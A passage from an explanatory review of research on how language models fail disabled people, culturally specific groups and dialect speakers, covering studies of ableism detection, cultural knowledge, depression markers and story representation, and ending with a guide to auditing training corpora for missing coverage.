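Other explanations are possible. The researchers limited answers to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which leaves little room to cover nine types of disability. Some questions also concern buildings and public spaces, where mobility and vision are obvious priorities. GPT-4.1, which scored the answers, was also one of the models tested, and it ranked first.

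In a further test, Dash and colleagues gave four models a list of all nine types and instructed them to cover each one where relevant. Coverage rose by only three to five percentage points, and no model covered more than 61% of the types. If the models had omitted speech or mental health only because the prompt didn't mention them, listing them should have raised coverage much more. The models may have run out of space, treated some types as irrelevant or lacked useful information about them.

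### Guesses about the person asking

A model may also make assumptions about whoever mentions a disability. In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the AccessEval questions and told them to guess the writer's gender, income, education, culture and location. Each guess had only two options, such as low or high income, and the questions contained almost no evidence for either.

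The models still guessed often, giving a definite answer to the ordinary questions 59% of the time on average. The rate was 15% for Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini and 94% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Mentioning a disability hardly changed these rates in most models. If fine-tuning had taught the models to be especially careful about disability, they should have declined to guess more often when one was mentioned.

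The models' guesses about who wrote a question changed when the question was about a disability. Qwen 2.5 72B guessed that the writer had a low income for fewer than 5% of ordinary questions but for 17.6% of those about learning disorders. Llama 3.2 3B guessed low income for 93% of questions about mobility and for every question about genetic and developmental disorders. Llama 3.3 70B guessed that the writer was a man for only 15% of questions about sensory and cognitive disorders.

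These results are better evidence of stereotyping than of omission. Disabled people have lower incomes on average in many countries, and a model could have learned that from accurate text and then applied it to an individual without good reason. Some of the changes may not concern disabled people. One question is about how parents can support the education of children with vision impairments, so a model that guesses a woman wrote it may be associating the question with mothers or teachers.

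### What disabled people consider ableist

In an early and widely cited study of language models as barriers for disabled people, Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) found that toxicity classifiers tend to rate text as more toxic when it mentions disability. Moderation systems that make this error can silence disabled people who are only describing themselves. More recent work has found that systems also miss hostility that disabled people recognise.

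In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) asked 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people to rate social media comments for toxicity and ableism on separate ten-point scales. They had chosen 175 comments as ableist and 25 as harmless. They also collected ratings from four language models and three commercial toxicity classifiers. The table gives the average ratings by people and language models.

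| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 3.2 |

The classifiers missed most of the hostility, giving the ableist comments average toxicity ratings between 3.3 and 4.0. The language models did much better. GPT-4's and Llama's average ableism ratings were closer than non-disabled people's to the ratings disabled people gave, so these models had not simply learned non-disabled people's views.

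Language models had the most trouble with remarks that sound kind. One comment told an autistic person to consider autism a gift because it "makes you smart". Disabled people rated it 9.7 out of 10 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.8. Models also scored some harmless comments too high. When one writer objected to a slur against people with dwarfism, disabled people rated the comment 1.3 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. The models seem to have based their ratings on the slur and missed the writer's objection to it.

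Part of the difference in ratings may come from the study's design, because Phutane and colleagues gave definitions of toxicity and ableism to the human raters but not to the models. The models' explanations are therefore better evidence of a gap in perspective than the ratings are. One comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude's explanation was that this was a "fundamental misunderstanding of disability", which is true but would apply to almost any ableist remark. A disabled participant explained that many blind people have some sight, so the claim is false. Disabled reviewers often found the models' explanations vague, clinical or judgmental.

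Smith and colleagues' study of GPT-4o's stories provides some counter-evidence. Disabled participants compared GPT-4o's notes on the ableism in those stories with notes based on other disabled people's comments. They agreed with both sets about equally, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's notes overall and 23.4% preferred the others. GPT-4o had helped write the second set by drafting summaries of the comments, which the researchers then edited. Participants also liked the style of GPT-4o's notes, so the preference doesn't show that its analysis was better.

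GPT-4o wrote these stories and, when asked, explained what was wrong with them. It must have learned a good deal of disabled people's criticism from its training text, yet it didn't apply that criticism when it wrote. Similarly, a model can define stressed BEEN but still misread it in a message. Training a model like GPT-4o on more guides to inclusive language might do little, because it already knows what they recommend.

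Models may also handle some kinds of ableism better than others. For *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four disabled evaluators labelled 525 pairs of prompts and model answers. Harm varied sharply by type of disability, and ordinary safety tests caught obvious failures but missed subtle ones that the evaluators recognised.

### How models read autistic people's words

Most of these tests use comments directed at disabled people. AUTALIC, a dataset of 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit, also includes posts in which autistic people talk to one another. Nine trained annotators, at least three of them neurodivergent, labelled the sentences as ableist or not, with three annotators per sentence. They could read the sentences before and after each one, because context can reverse the meaning. "Autistic people are broken" is ableist when it is the writer's opinion, but not when the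 writer is quoting an organisation to disagree with it.

Rizvi and colleagues tested how well four small models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, detect ableist sentences. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of ableist sentences a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. DeepSeek scored up to 0.59, while the other three scored 0.34 or less. In one set of sentences that all the annotators had considered harmless, Llama 3 marked 42 as ableist, 29 of which came from discussions within the autistic community. A forum that used this model to filter out ableism could remove autistic people's own conversations about prejudice.

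Further training on AUTALIC raised BERT's F1 score from 0.43 to 0.90. This gain is weaker evidence for omission than it appears, because about 90% of the sentences were not ableist, and some ways of averaging F1 would give about 0.85 to a program that never flagged anything. The training sentences also came with the annotators' labels, so BERT may have learned how these annotators defined ableism without understanding autistic people's writing any better. The annotators agreed only modestly with each other, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

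*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, looked more closely at the reasons four small models gave for their labels. The models regularly accepted sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", but flagged "aspie" and "autie" even when autistic people used the words for themselves. "Aspie" is controversial among autistic people too, so the right label depends on who is speaking. One writer compared talking to non-autistic people to "playing a game of chess with a color I cannot see". Only Google's Gemma 2 recognised the figure of speech, and Llama 3 replied that the sentence was not about autistic people.

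One would expect this pattern from a corpus in which clinicians wrote most of the text about autism. The researchers tried to correct it by adding examples to the prompt, including 58 in which people had labelled medical descriptions of autism as ableist, but the models still accepted such descriptions. But small models often make poor use of long prompts, so this result doesn't show that adding similar text to pretraining would fail.

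Fine-tuning could also explain the flagged words. A model that has learned to avoid slurs may treat any label for a group as dangerous, whoever uses it. That would also fit Claude's reaction to the comment about dwarfism. Fine-tuning wouldn't explain why models accept "deficit", unless the people who rated their answers shared the medical view. Comparing base models with the assistants built from them would help separate these causes, but none of these studies did so. Nearly all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

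### Messages written by disabled people

Labelling an autistic person's sentence is a different task from answering that person's question. AccessEval doesn't test how models answer questions written by disabled people, because GPT-4o drafted its questions, using labels such as "Genetic and Developmental Disorders" that few people would use to describe themselves. None of these studies tested how well a chatbot understands requests from dyslexic people, Deaf people whose first language is a sign language, people with aphasia (a loss of language after brain damage) or people who use communication devices, though research on assistive technology may include such tests.

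Models may cope well with many dyslexic misspellings, since randomly damaged spelling did little harm in Yang's experiments. Mistakes that produce another real word are probably harder. Context usually makes the meaning clear when someone types "form" for "from", but it may not when a person with aphasia writes "sister" and means "daughter", because the sentence still reads as correct.

Short messages can be ambiguous too. Typing on a communication device is often slow, so a user may leave words out. If a user types "No pain medicine", they could mean that they have run out of it or that they don't want any. A model that has mostly seen full sentences might assume the more common meaning without asking. Training it on more messages from device users might teach it how they usually phrase each meaning, but some messages will still be ambiguous to any reader, so the model should also be trained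 to ask when it sees one.

A paired test could measure these failures directly. Disabled writers would send a request as they normally type it, then explain what they meant in as much detail as they like, with help if they want it. Researchers would compare the model's answers to the two versions. To find out whether missing training text caused any difference, they would then train the model on similar messages from other writers and repeat the test.

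## Culturally specific experience

A model can fail people from a little-documented culture because it lacks information about one of their practices. It can also replace that practice with a more common one, as when it depicts a Korean person in a kimono. Or it can get the facts right but misrepresent what an experience means to the people who live it.

Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way*, illustrate this last problem with a short story. An 11-year-old Romanian boy asks an AI system for male role models, and it suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu because he played a large part in the country's history. He did, but historical importance doesn't make someone a good role model, and a person who had grown up with the memory of the regime would be unlikely to confuse the two.

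### Tracing an answer to the corpus

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested what OLMo-7B, a base model with a public, searchable training corpus, had learned about 110 cultures, nearly all defined by country. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and similar ones about what the neighbour was wearing. The model completed the sentence 300 times for each culture and topic, and a second model picked out the foods and garments.

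For each item, the researchers then searched the corpus for documents that could have taught OLMo-7B to link it with the culture. A page that contains both "kimono" and "Japan" is weak evidence if it also lists 50 other countries, so they scored how far each document was about the culture in question:

signal-to-noise score = log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of all other cultures)

A document that mentions Japan eight times and other countries four times scores log₂ 2, or 1. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A score of 0 or more means the culture comes up at least as often as all the others combined. Li and colleagues counted such a document if the item and the culture appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, which was the model's maximum input length in training. If the score was between −1 and 0, the item and the culture had to be no more than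 two sentences apart.

They next worked out what share of all the documents containing an item linked it to a given culture. They did this for every culture for which the model had produced the item, and converted the shares to z-scores:

z = (this culture's share − average share) / standard deviation of the shares

The researchers classed an item as memorised for a culture if that culture's z-score was at least 2.6. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one value in 200 would be that high. Biryani met the threshold for India because it was strongly associated with that country in the documents, while roast turkey was not so strongly associated with any one culture. For items produced for five or fewer cultures, where z-scores are unreliable, the researchers chose the culture with the largest share, if that share was above 1/110.

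As a check on the tracing method, 257 people born in eight of the countries judged whether items were typical of their own culture. Their judgments agreed fairly well with the method's results (F1 scores of 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food). Some of the disagreements favoured the method. For example, it had linked business suits with Japan, where many people wear them, although nobody would call them a Japanese cultural garment.

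### What OLMo-7B had learned

| | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures with at least one memorised item, out of 110 | 97 | 45 |
| Average number of memorised items per culture | about 11 | about 2 |
| Correlation between a culture's memorised items and the documents mentioning it | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Share of answers with generic items | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Share of answers with items memorised for another culture | 11% | 4% |
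| Share of answers with items memorised for the right culture | 4.1% | 0.8% |

Li and colleagues called an item generic if the model produced it for at least half of the cultures, as it did with chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. Almost every generic garment appeared, on average, at least 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorised garments. The more an item outnumbered the memorised ones, the more cultures the model produced it for.

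The more documents there were about a culture's food or clothing, the more often those items appeared in the model's answers about people from other cultures (correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing). Memorised foods made up 42.2% of the answers about Mexicans but none of those about Trinidadians.

This fits the general link between frequency and recall, but the method itself may produce part of the correlation. When two countries share a dish, the one with more documents will usually supply more of the evidence, and the z-score threshold tends to assign the dish to only one of them. Even if the corpus tied a dish equally to two countries and to no others, the model would have to produce it for about 16 countries before either could reach 2.6. An item the model produces for only six or seven countries can't reach the threshold, because the highest possible z-score among n values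 is √(n − 1).

Li and colleagues list biryani as memorised for India and treat its appearance in answers about Pakistanis as borrowing, although biryani is also a Pakistani dish. They also credit the hijab to Iran and count it as borrowed when a Saudi wears it. The kimono in answers about South Koreans is a real substitution, but the counts of 97 and 45 probably understate what the model had learned about countries that share food and dress with better-documented neighbours.

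A generic answer isn't necessarily a failure either. The prompt is about what a neighbour is probably wearing, and in much of the world a shirt and jeans is a good guess. The phrase "my neighbor" in an English sentence may also suggest someone who has emigrated. A model that predicted a yukata for every Japanese neighbour would show more cultural knowledge but make worse predictions. The test shows what a model tends to mention when it isn't asked directly about a culture's dress. With a direct question, it might do better even on a culture with no memorised garments.

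Li and colleagues did not change the corpus and retrain the model, so the evidence that scarcity caused the gaps is correlational. They studied one small base model, which is now far behind the best systems. When they repeated part of the analysis with a slightly newer OLMo-7B on ten cultures, the correlations with document counts were 0.83 for food and 0.59 for clothing. Both models belong to the same family, so the result is weak evidence of how today's assistants behave.

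### Tests of everyday knowledge

BLEnD, first released in 2024, is a benchmark of everyday knowledge, with questions such as when people eat dinner or what snack schoolchildren usually have. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended it to more than 30 combinations of language and place. For each new combination, at least five local people answered the questions without a search engine or language model. They could give up to three answers per question, since many questions have no single right answer.

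The researchers ran the benchmark as an open competition and also tested GPT-4.1 themselves. They suspected that newer models had trained on the original questions, because some entries got perfect scores on the older Chinese set. The table therefore shows the percentage of questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly on new sets only. The multiple-choice questions were all in English.

| Place | Short answers in English | Short answers in a local language | Multiple choice |
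|---|---|---|---|
| France | 67.4 | 78.6 (French) | 97.4 |
| Ecuador | 61.2 | 53.2 (Spanish) | 99.2 |
| Ireland | 60.0 | 41.0 (Irish) | 91.1 |
| Sweden | 59.0 | 61.6 (Swedish) | 92.4 |
| Egypt | 58.2 | 64.6 (Arabic) | 94.3 |
| Bulgaria | 57.0 | 60.2 (Bulgarian) | 99.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 54.4 | 61.4 (Arabic) | 89.4 |
| Japan | 54.0 | 66.4 (Japanese) | 89.0 |
| Basque Country | 53.6 | 46.0 (Basque) | 93.2 |
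| Morocco | 43.4 | 31.2 (Arabic) | 84.9 |

Across all the new sets, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, averaged 59.5% on short answers and 92.7% on multiple choice. Its best short-answer score was 85.2%, for Singapore in English, and its worst was for Morocco in Arabic. The top-ranked team on short answers gave a newer model, GPT-5.2, retrieved passages about each region and also averaged 59.5%.

The large gap between the two formats suggests that models often recognise a local practice they would not have named. That would match what Calderon and colleagues found with rare facts from Wikipedia. But multiple choice is also easier because the wrong options are answers from other countries, so a model can eliminate them if it knows those countries well.

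Scoring also explains some of the gap. A short answer counts as correct only if it matches a local person's answer, apart from small differences such as accents and word endings. One team had people check its Persian answers and found that the score should have been 18 points higher. Even a lifelong resident might miss some questions, because five local people won't name everything that people in their country eat for breakfast.

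Comparing scores in English and the local language helps to separate gaps in a model's knowledge of a place from weakness in its language. GPT-4.1 scored 19 points higher on questions about Irish life in English than in Irish, so much of its trouble in Irish was probably linguistic. For questions about Japan and France, scores were higher in the local language, perhaps because people there write about daily habits mainly for one another, leaving less about them in English. Scores for Morocco were low in both languages, which looks more like missing knowledge, although the automatic scoring could have affected Arabic more than English.

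Some wrong answers also describe a custom the country is famous for instead of everyday life. Ousidhoum and colleagues describe one team that noticed stereotypes in answers about Japan. Another team, responding to errors it had seen during development, prompted the model to prefer current everyday habits to historical or ceremonial customs. A model can therefore miss a local everyday practice by substituting either a common practice from elsewhere or the local custom that outsiders write about most.

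### When signs of depression don't carry over

Psychologists have found that people with depression tend to use "I", "me" and "my" more often, and some researchers have built programs that estimate depression from such patterns. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether these patterns hold for both Black and white Americans.

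Researchers recruited 868 people, half of them Black and half white, with the two groups matched by age and gender. Participants filled in a standard depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts. White participants with more severe depression used "I" and related words more. Black participants used these words more overall, but how much they used them was not related to the severity of their depression.

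The researchers also found 23 groups of negative words associated with depression in the whole sample. The association differed significantly by race for five of them, including words about self-criticism, worthlessness and not belonging. Use of all five rose with depression in white participants but not in Black participants. For the other 18, the researchers found no clear difference by race, so the study doesn't show that Black people's posts lack signs of depression.

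Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict the questionnaire scores from the posts. They trained separate models on similar amounts of text from each group, and tested both on people whose posts they had left out of training. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Model | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on white participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
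| Trained on Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black people's posts did not help, and the resulting model predicted depression slightly better for white participants than for Black participants. By the working test for bias by omission, this counts against a shortage of training examples being the only problem. It suggests that Black participants' posts contained fewer signs of depression that these methods could detect.

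However, the test used posts from only 434 people in each group, and Penn Medicine quotes Rai as saying that the models may need more data to learn the patterns in Black people's language. Stigma could also have kept those patterns off Facebook. The methods, word counts and BERT, were also old. De Freitas (2024) points out in a published reply, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, that BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer models were trained on far more varied text.

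De Freitas mainly objects that Facebook is public. People who expect prejudice may share feelings of depression only with friends, in private messages or in therapy. If so, a model that scans public posts will miss those feelings however well it interprets Black people's language. The original study can't separate this explanation from a difference in how people express depression, because it covered only one setting.

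Newer work compares ways of writing and speaking rather than races, and suggests that setting matters. In *Fabla*, a study of 73 people who kept diaries, more depressed participants used more first-person pronouns and negative words when they spoke but not when they typed. None of these links remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* examined 113 language features in eight tasks and found significant links with symptoms in only three. Markers this unstable could fail in a new group for reasons unrelated to culture.

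Even if the cause is unclear, a program that scans social media for early signs of rising depression could overlook Black communities. Researchers and health officials have tested such programs, according to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*. *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities* cites evidence that African Americans more often have prolonged depressive symptoms than white Americans, so it is particularly important for a screening program to detect depression in Black communities.

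A related problem arises when someone describes distress to a chatbot in terms that don't match a clinical checklist. *Psychologist in a Pocket*, an older study that compiled a list of words for a depression-screening app, found that the way people express distress can differ from diagnostic wording, and that each culture has its own expressions. In Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, *kufungisisa* means "thinking too much" and is a recognised way of talking about serious distress. A model could translate the word correctly but miss the distress, and respond with tips for people who overanalyse their decisions.

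That response is hypothetical, and none of these studies tested whether current chatbots understand such expressions. But De Freitas reports earlier work in which mental health apps responded better to explicit statements about self-harm than to vague ones. People whose communities speak about suffering indirectly would be more likely to get the worse responses.

### People missing from stories

When a user asks for a story without specifying who is in it, the model chooses the characters. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from five models widely used in 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts asked for stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships, and never mentioned race. Half described an ordinary situation, such as a student who excels in science. The other half gave one character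 more power than another, such as a star student who helps a struggling one.

The researchers estimated race from first names. For most groups they used Florida voter records, which cover 27 million people who stated their race. If 70% of the voters with a certain name were white, each character with that name counted as 0.7 of a white character. They then compared the totals with the US population:

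representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the population

In the ordinary stories, white characters appeared more often than their share of the population would predict, with a median ratio between 1.25 and 1.34 depending on the subject. Every other racial group appeared less often than its share would predict, with median ratios below 1. The lowest was 0.22, for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work.

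Distinctively Native American or Pacific Islander names were almost absent from the stories. None of the models produced more than a handful of names with over a 10% chance of belonging to a Native American, or over a 24% chance of belonging to a Pacific Islander. The method exaggerates the gap for Native Americans, because they are a small share of Florida's voters and many have first names that are common in other groups. But the researchers also searched the stories for terms such as "Native American" and "Samoa" and for the names of Native nations. They found few mentions overall and none of most nations.

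Characters from other groups appeared much more often as the person being helped. In stories about school, "Maria" was a struggling student 13,580 times and a star student 364 times, while "Sarah" was a struggling student 5,939 times and a star student 10,925 times. In one story by Claude 2.0, a boy named John tutors Maria in Spanish, even though she has just moved from Mexico.

The missing names could come from a scarcity of text containing them, or from a model's tendency to choose the most common names. "Sarah" alone appeared about 16 times for every 100 ordinary stories about school. Maria's role is a different problem, closer to stereotyping, because the models produced the name but used it for a particular kind of character. Shieh and colleagues did not trace either pattern to the training text or compare base models with fine-tuned ones, so their study can't show what caused them.

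Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same stories for other countries. In the 250,000 ordinary stories, a foreign country or nationality described a character 210 times and referred to something else, such as a cuisine, language or travel destination, 11,620 times. Fewer than one in 1,000 of these stories therefore identified a character by a foreign nationality. The prompts asked for Americans and allowed only 100 words, so there was little reason to mention where anyone's family came from.

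The characters' roles are harder to attribute to the prompts. In stories where one character had more power than another, the less powerful character had a foreign nationality 8,919 times and the more powerful one 145 times. Characters from a group of countries that included Haiti, Kenya and Nepal were patients of an American doctor in more than half of their appearances.

Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt puts other countries first by having GPT-4.1 Nano write 292,500 stories with powerful characters from 195 countries. Foreigners in lesser roles almost disappeared, appearing in only 172 stories. But stories set in Africa, Asia and Latin America more often included phrases such as "bustling market" and "mango tree", while those about richer countries more often mentioned final exams and coffee breaks. A model can therefore give a Kenyan doctor the leading role and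 still describe the setting as an outsider would.

Newer and larger models still have this problem. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), of the AI testing company Giskard, analysed more than 650,000 stories from 23 leading models in ten languages. The harmful stereotypes they found were usually specific to one language or cultural region, and shifted towards locally prominent groups when the prompt changed language, so an audit in English would miss many of them.

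### Is culture more than national dishes?

Much of this research treats each country as a single culture and measures a model's knowledge of it through food, clothes and holidays, which can itself be a caricature. If a developer improved a model's score by adding text about national costumes, the model might become more likely to mention costumes when someone asked about life in that country today.

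National categories also leave people out. Li and colleagues used a list of 110 cultures that has an entry for the United States but none for African Americans, so their test can't show whether a model knows what it means to suck one's teeth. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of 195 countries omits territories, stateless peoples and Indigenous nations. *SDUs DAISY* (2026), a benchmark of Danish culture, draws on officially defined national heritage, which provides authoritative answers but favours what a state has chosen to celebrate.

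People differ even within the same category. Mihalcea and colleagues note that many people belong to more than one culture, and that culture includes habits, beliefs, tastes and the feelings attached to words. In *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, an interview study of disabled people who use generative AI, one participant asked ChatGPT for captions for a youth conference and got slang that she thought would offend Black young people. The model had apparently identified a group and written as if all its members talked alike.

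*Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) argues that cultural knowledge lies on a continuum, from practices found in many regions to those found in only one place, and that existing benchmarks don't capture this. Biryani and the hijab belong somewhere in the middle, so assigning either to one country produces odd results. A score for how widely people share a practice would help researchers distinguish wrong answers from answers that describe a practice common to several cultures.

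Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that they define culture more narrowly than an anthropologist would, and say they did so to keep the work feasible. Their results suggest that country is still a useful category. In Tamil, GPT-4.1 scored 65.2% on short answers about Singapore but only 38.6% on those about Sri Lanka. A test organised by language alone would have hidden that gap. But scores for Singapore ranged from 65.2% in Tamil to 85.2% in English, so a single national figure would also have hidden a large difference.

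Questions about food are practical because local people can check the answers. Questionnaires about values test deeper aspects of a culture, though models' answers to them can be unstable. A low score on everyday customs is good evidence that a model will serve people badly, at least when they ask about those customs. A high score is much less informative. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 99.2% of the multiple-choice questions about Bulgaria, but that doesn't show whether it would understand a Bulgarian describing a death in the family.

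## How to audit for missing coverage

A model can score well on a general benchmark and still fail a group whose language hardly appears in it. An auditor who suspects such a gap has to start with the group, find out how the model fails its members, and then check whether missing training text is the cause. The table shows one way to do this.

| Step | What the auditor can learn | Possible if the corpus is secret? |
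|---|---|---|
| Name the group with its members | Which words, situations and errors matter | Yes |
| Search the corpus | How much relevant text there is, and of what kind | No, though public web crawls give a rough idea |
| Build paired tests | Whether two versions of a request really mean the same | Yes |
| Run the tests at each training stage | Where a failure first appears | Only on the finished model, unless the developer releases earlier versions |
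| Have members judge the answers | Whether the model understood the request | Yes |
| Trace failures back to data | Which text could have taught the right or wrong reading | No |

### Name the group with its members

The definition of the group should fit the suspected failure. An audit of AAL covers people who write in AAL, so it provides little evidence about Black Americans who write to chatbots in mainstream English. Official lists of minorities can also mislead. Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025), in *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, note that Germany's Danish minority of about 50,000 people is not marginalised, while its 2.5 million refugees are.

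Community members can tell the auditor what they use chatbots for, which expressions outsiders misunderstand, and what a good answer looks like. Some speakers of African American Language (AAL) want a chatbot to understand AAL but reply in mainstream English, so an auditor who counted every mainstream reply as a failure would penalize answers those speakers want.

Ideally, members also write the test questions. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, call this the gold standard but acknowledge that recruiting people takes time and money that outside auditors often lack.

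### Search the corpus

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that can count a phrase in trillions of tokens without reading them all for each query. It sorts every position in a corpus by the text that begins there. All the places where "she been married" begins are then next to each other in the sorted list, so the engine only has to find the first and last to count them. Most searches take a fraction of a second. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation lists the searchable corpora, which include C4, RedPajama and the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train one of the OLMo 2 models.

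These indexes are several times larger than the text they cover. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025, using a compressed index 44% of the size of the text. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* also lists the July 2025 crawl. An auditor who can't see a company's corpus can search these crawls to estimate what text its developers had to choose from, but not what they kept.

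The auditor has to read a sample of the search results as well as count them. A search for "she been married" also finds "Had she been married longer" and "Has she been married before?", which are mainstream English. Even the real AAL examples don't show whether the writer would have stressed "been".

A search can also report no matches when some exist. This can happen in infini-gram when a search combines two common terms, such as "birds" and "oil" (the example in its documentation), because the tool checks only a random sample of the documents that contain them. A search for one spelling also misses others, so an auditor looking for "finna" should also try "fitna" and "fixna".

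Duplicate documents can make coverage look better than it is. *What's In My Big Data?* found that about half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, so a thousand search matches might be one song lyric reposted many times. The study's tools include a search engine and programs that scan a whole corpus to count duplicates, measure document lengths and tally source websites. The code is public, but auditors may have to host the search index themselves.

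*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) uses a language model to suggest related search terms, which extends the search beyond exact matches. For a question about "vicarious trauma", the model adds "compassion fatigue". With these suggestions, the keywords could find 85% of the relevant documents on a standard search test, up from 70%. But a model with gaps in its own training text might not suggest the words a community uses. For example, it might miss "suck-teeth" as a term related to annoyance, so community members should supply their own terms first.

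Phrase searches are also a poor way to find grammatical features, because "he running" is only one of many sentences that leave out "is". Dialect-feature detectors identify the grammatical pattern instead. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) presents detectors for 22 features of Indian English, developed using annotated conversations and minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one feature. Linguists can write minimal pairs even for a dialect that has no annotated corpus.

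An auditor should test a detector on text of known origin before trusting it. For AAL, one source is the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of recorded interviews with transcripts. The auditor can run the detector on the transcripts to measure how much AAL it misses, and on mainstream text to measure how often it mislabels that text as AAL.

False alarms matter most when a dialect is rare. Suppose 100 documents in a million are AAL, and a detector finds 90% of them but flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 90 AAL documents and about 1,000 others, so only 8% of the flagged documents will be AAL. This may partly explain why Deas and colleagues' judges so often disagreed with the AAL classifier.

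Better documentation would save auditors much of this work. *What's In My Big Data?* cites repeated calls for it, including Bender and Friedman (2018) and Gebru and colleagues (2021), but notes that developers usually describe how they built a web-scale corpus without documenting its contents. Useful documentation would state which varieties of a language the corpus covers, and who wrote the text and in what setting. Even with perfect documentation, an auditor wouldn't know how much text is enough, because nobody has established how many examples of stressed BEEN a model needs.

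### Build paired tests

The easiest way to create dialect versions of test questions is to apply grammatical rules to mainstream sentences. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) describes the best-known tool for English. The tool uses a database in which linguists recorded how common 235 features are in 51 varieties. It applies features that are obligatory in the chosen dialect every time, rare features 30% of the time, and those in between 60% of the time.

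Native speakers checked the output, and every rule was at least 81% accurate. However, there were 29 judges for Chicano English and only one for urban African American English. The tool also changes grammar and some spellings but not vocabulary, so it can't test whether a model correctly interprets dialect words such as "suck-teeth".

Harvey and colleagues also found that the tool covered some dialects more fully than others. The database lists 76 features for Appalachian English that are at least occasionally used, but only 32 for Chicano English. Many of the Chicano English versions came out identical to the originals, while some Appalachian versions had so many changes that the researchers had to discard them. A model might therefore seem to handle Chicano English better only because the test included fewer of its features.

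*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) adds that real speakers may not use these features the same way when writing exam-style questions. Language models can also rewrite questions, as GPT-4o did for *EnDive* (2025) after seeing three examples of each dialect. But Harvey and colleagues advise against this because models tend to exaggerate dialects, and Oh and colleagues warn that it can reproduce the biases the test is meant to detect.

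Questions written by native speakers are more realistic and include the community's own vocabulary, but Oh and colleagues consider them too expensive to produce in large numbers. Text written by people can also differ from its mainstream version in ways unrelated to dialect. Harvey and colleagues examined the collection of tweets from which Hofmann and colleagues drew their matched pairs. Paid workers had written the mainstream versions, and in more than 10% of pairs the AAL original contained more swear words. The swearing, rather than the dialect, might therefore explain a model's negative response to the original.

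Rule-generated and human-written test items can give different results. All the reward models Mire and colleagues tested scored mainstream English above rule-generated AAL, but about half scored AAL higher when people had written both versions. A sensible audit would use rules to test many single features with little effort, then check the important results on text by native speakers. Recorded speech is especially useful for testing stressed BEEN, because a transcript leaves out the stress.

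Some auditors test for bias by naming the group instead of changing the wording, as AccessEval does when it adds a disability to a question. This can distort the results. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial labels into otherwise identical sentences and had models judge the tone. The models wrongly rated sentences about white people as negative unusually often. The researchers suspect the cause is reporting bias, which makes phrases like "white president" unusual in text.

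Auditors should also avoid scoring answers with the same rules that produced the dialect text. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained a model on rule-generated Korean dialects and measured how much of the improvement from real dialect data it achieved. When the score was a count of dialect words from a known list, the model achieved 91.8% of the improvement. When Han withheld a fifth of those words from the rules and scored the model only on them, the figure fell to 8.1%, because the model had mostly learned the words the rules gave it. Measures that didn't depend on the word list hardly changed.

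Published test items can also end up in training text. Xu and colleagues checked for this by breaking each item into overlapping 50-character pieces and searching for them in web text. They counted an item as contaminated if at least 80% of its pieces appeared. Of 24 widely used benchmarks, 12 had noticeable contamination, and in one it reached 40%. CORAAL's transcripts are public, so a model may have been trained on them. An auditor should therefore keep some new items private.

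### Decide how many pairs are enough

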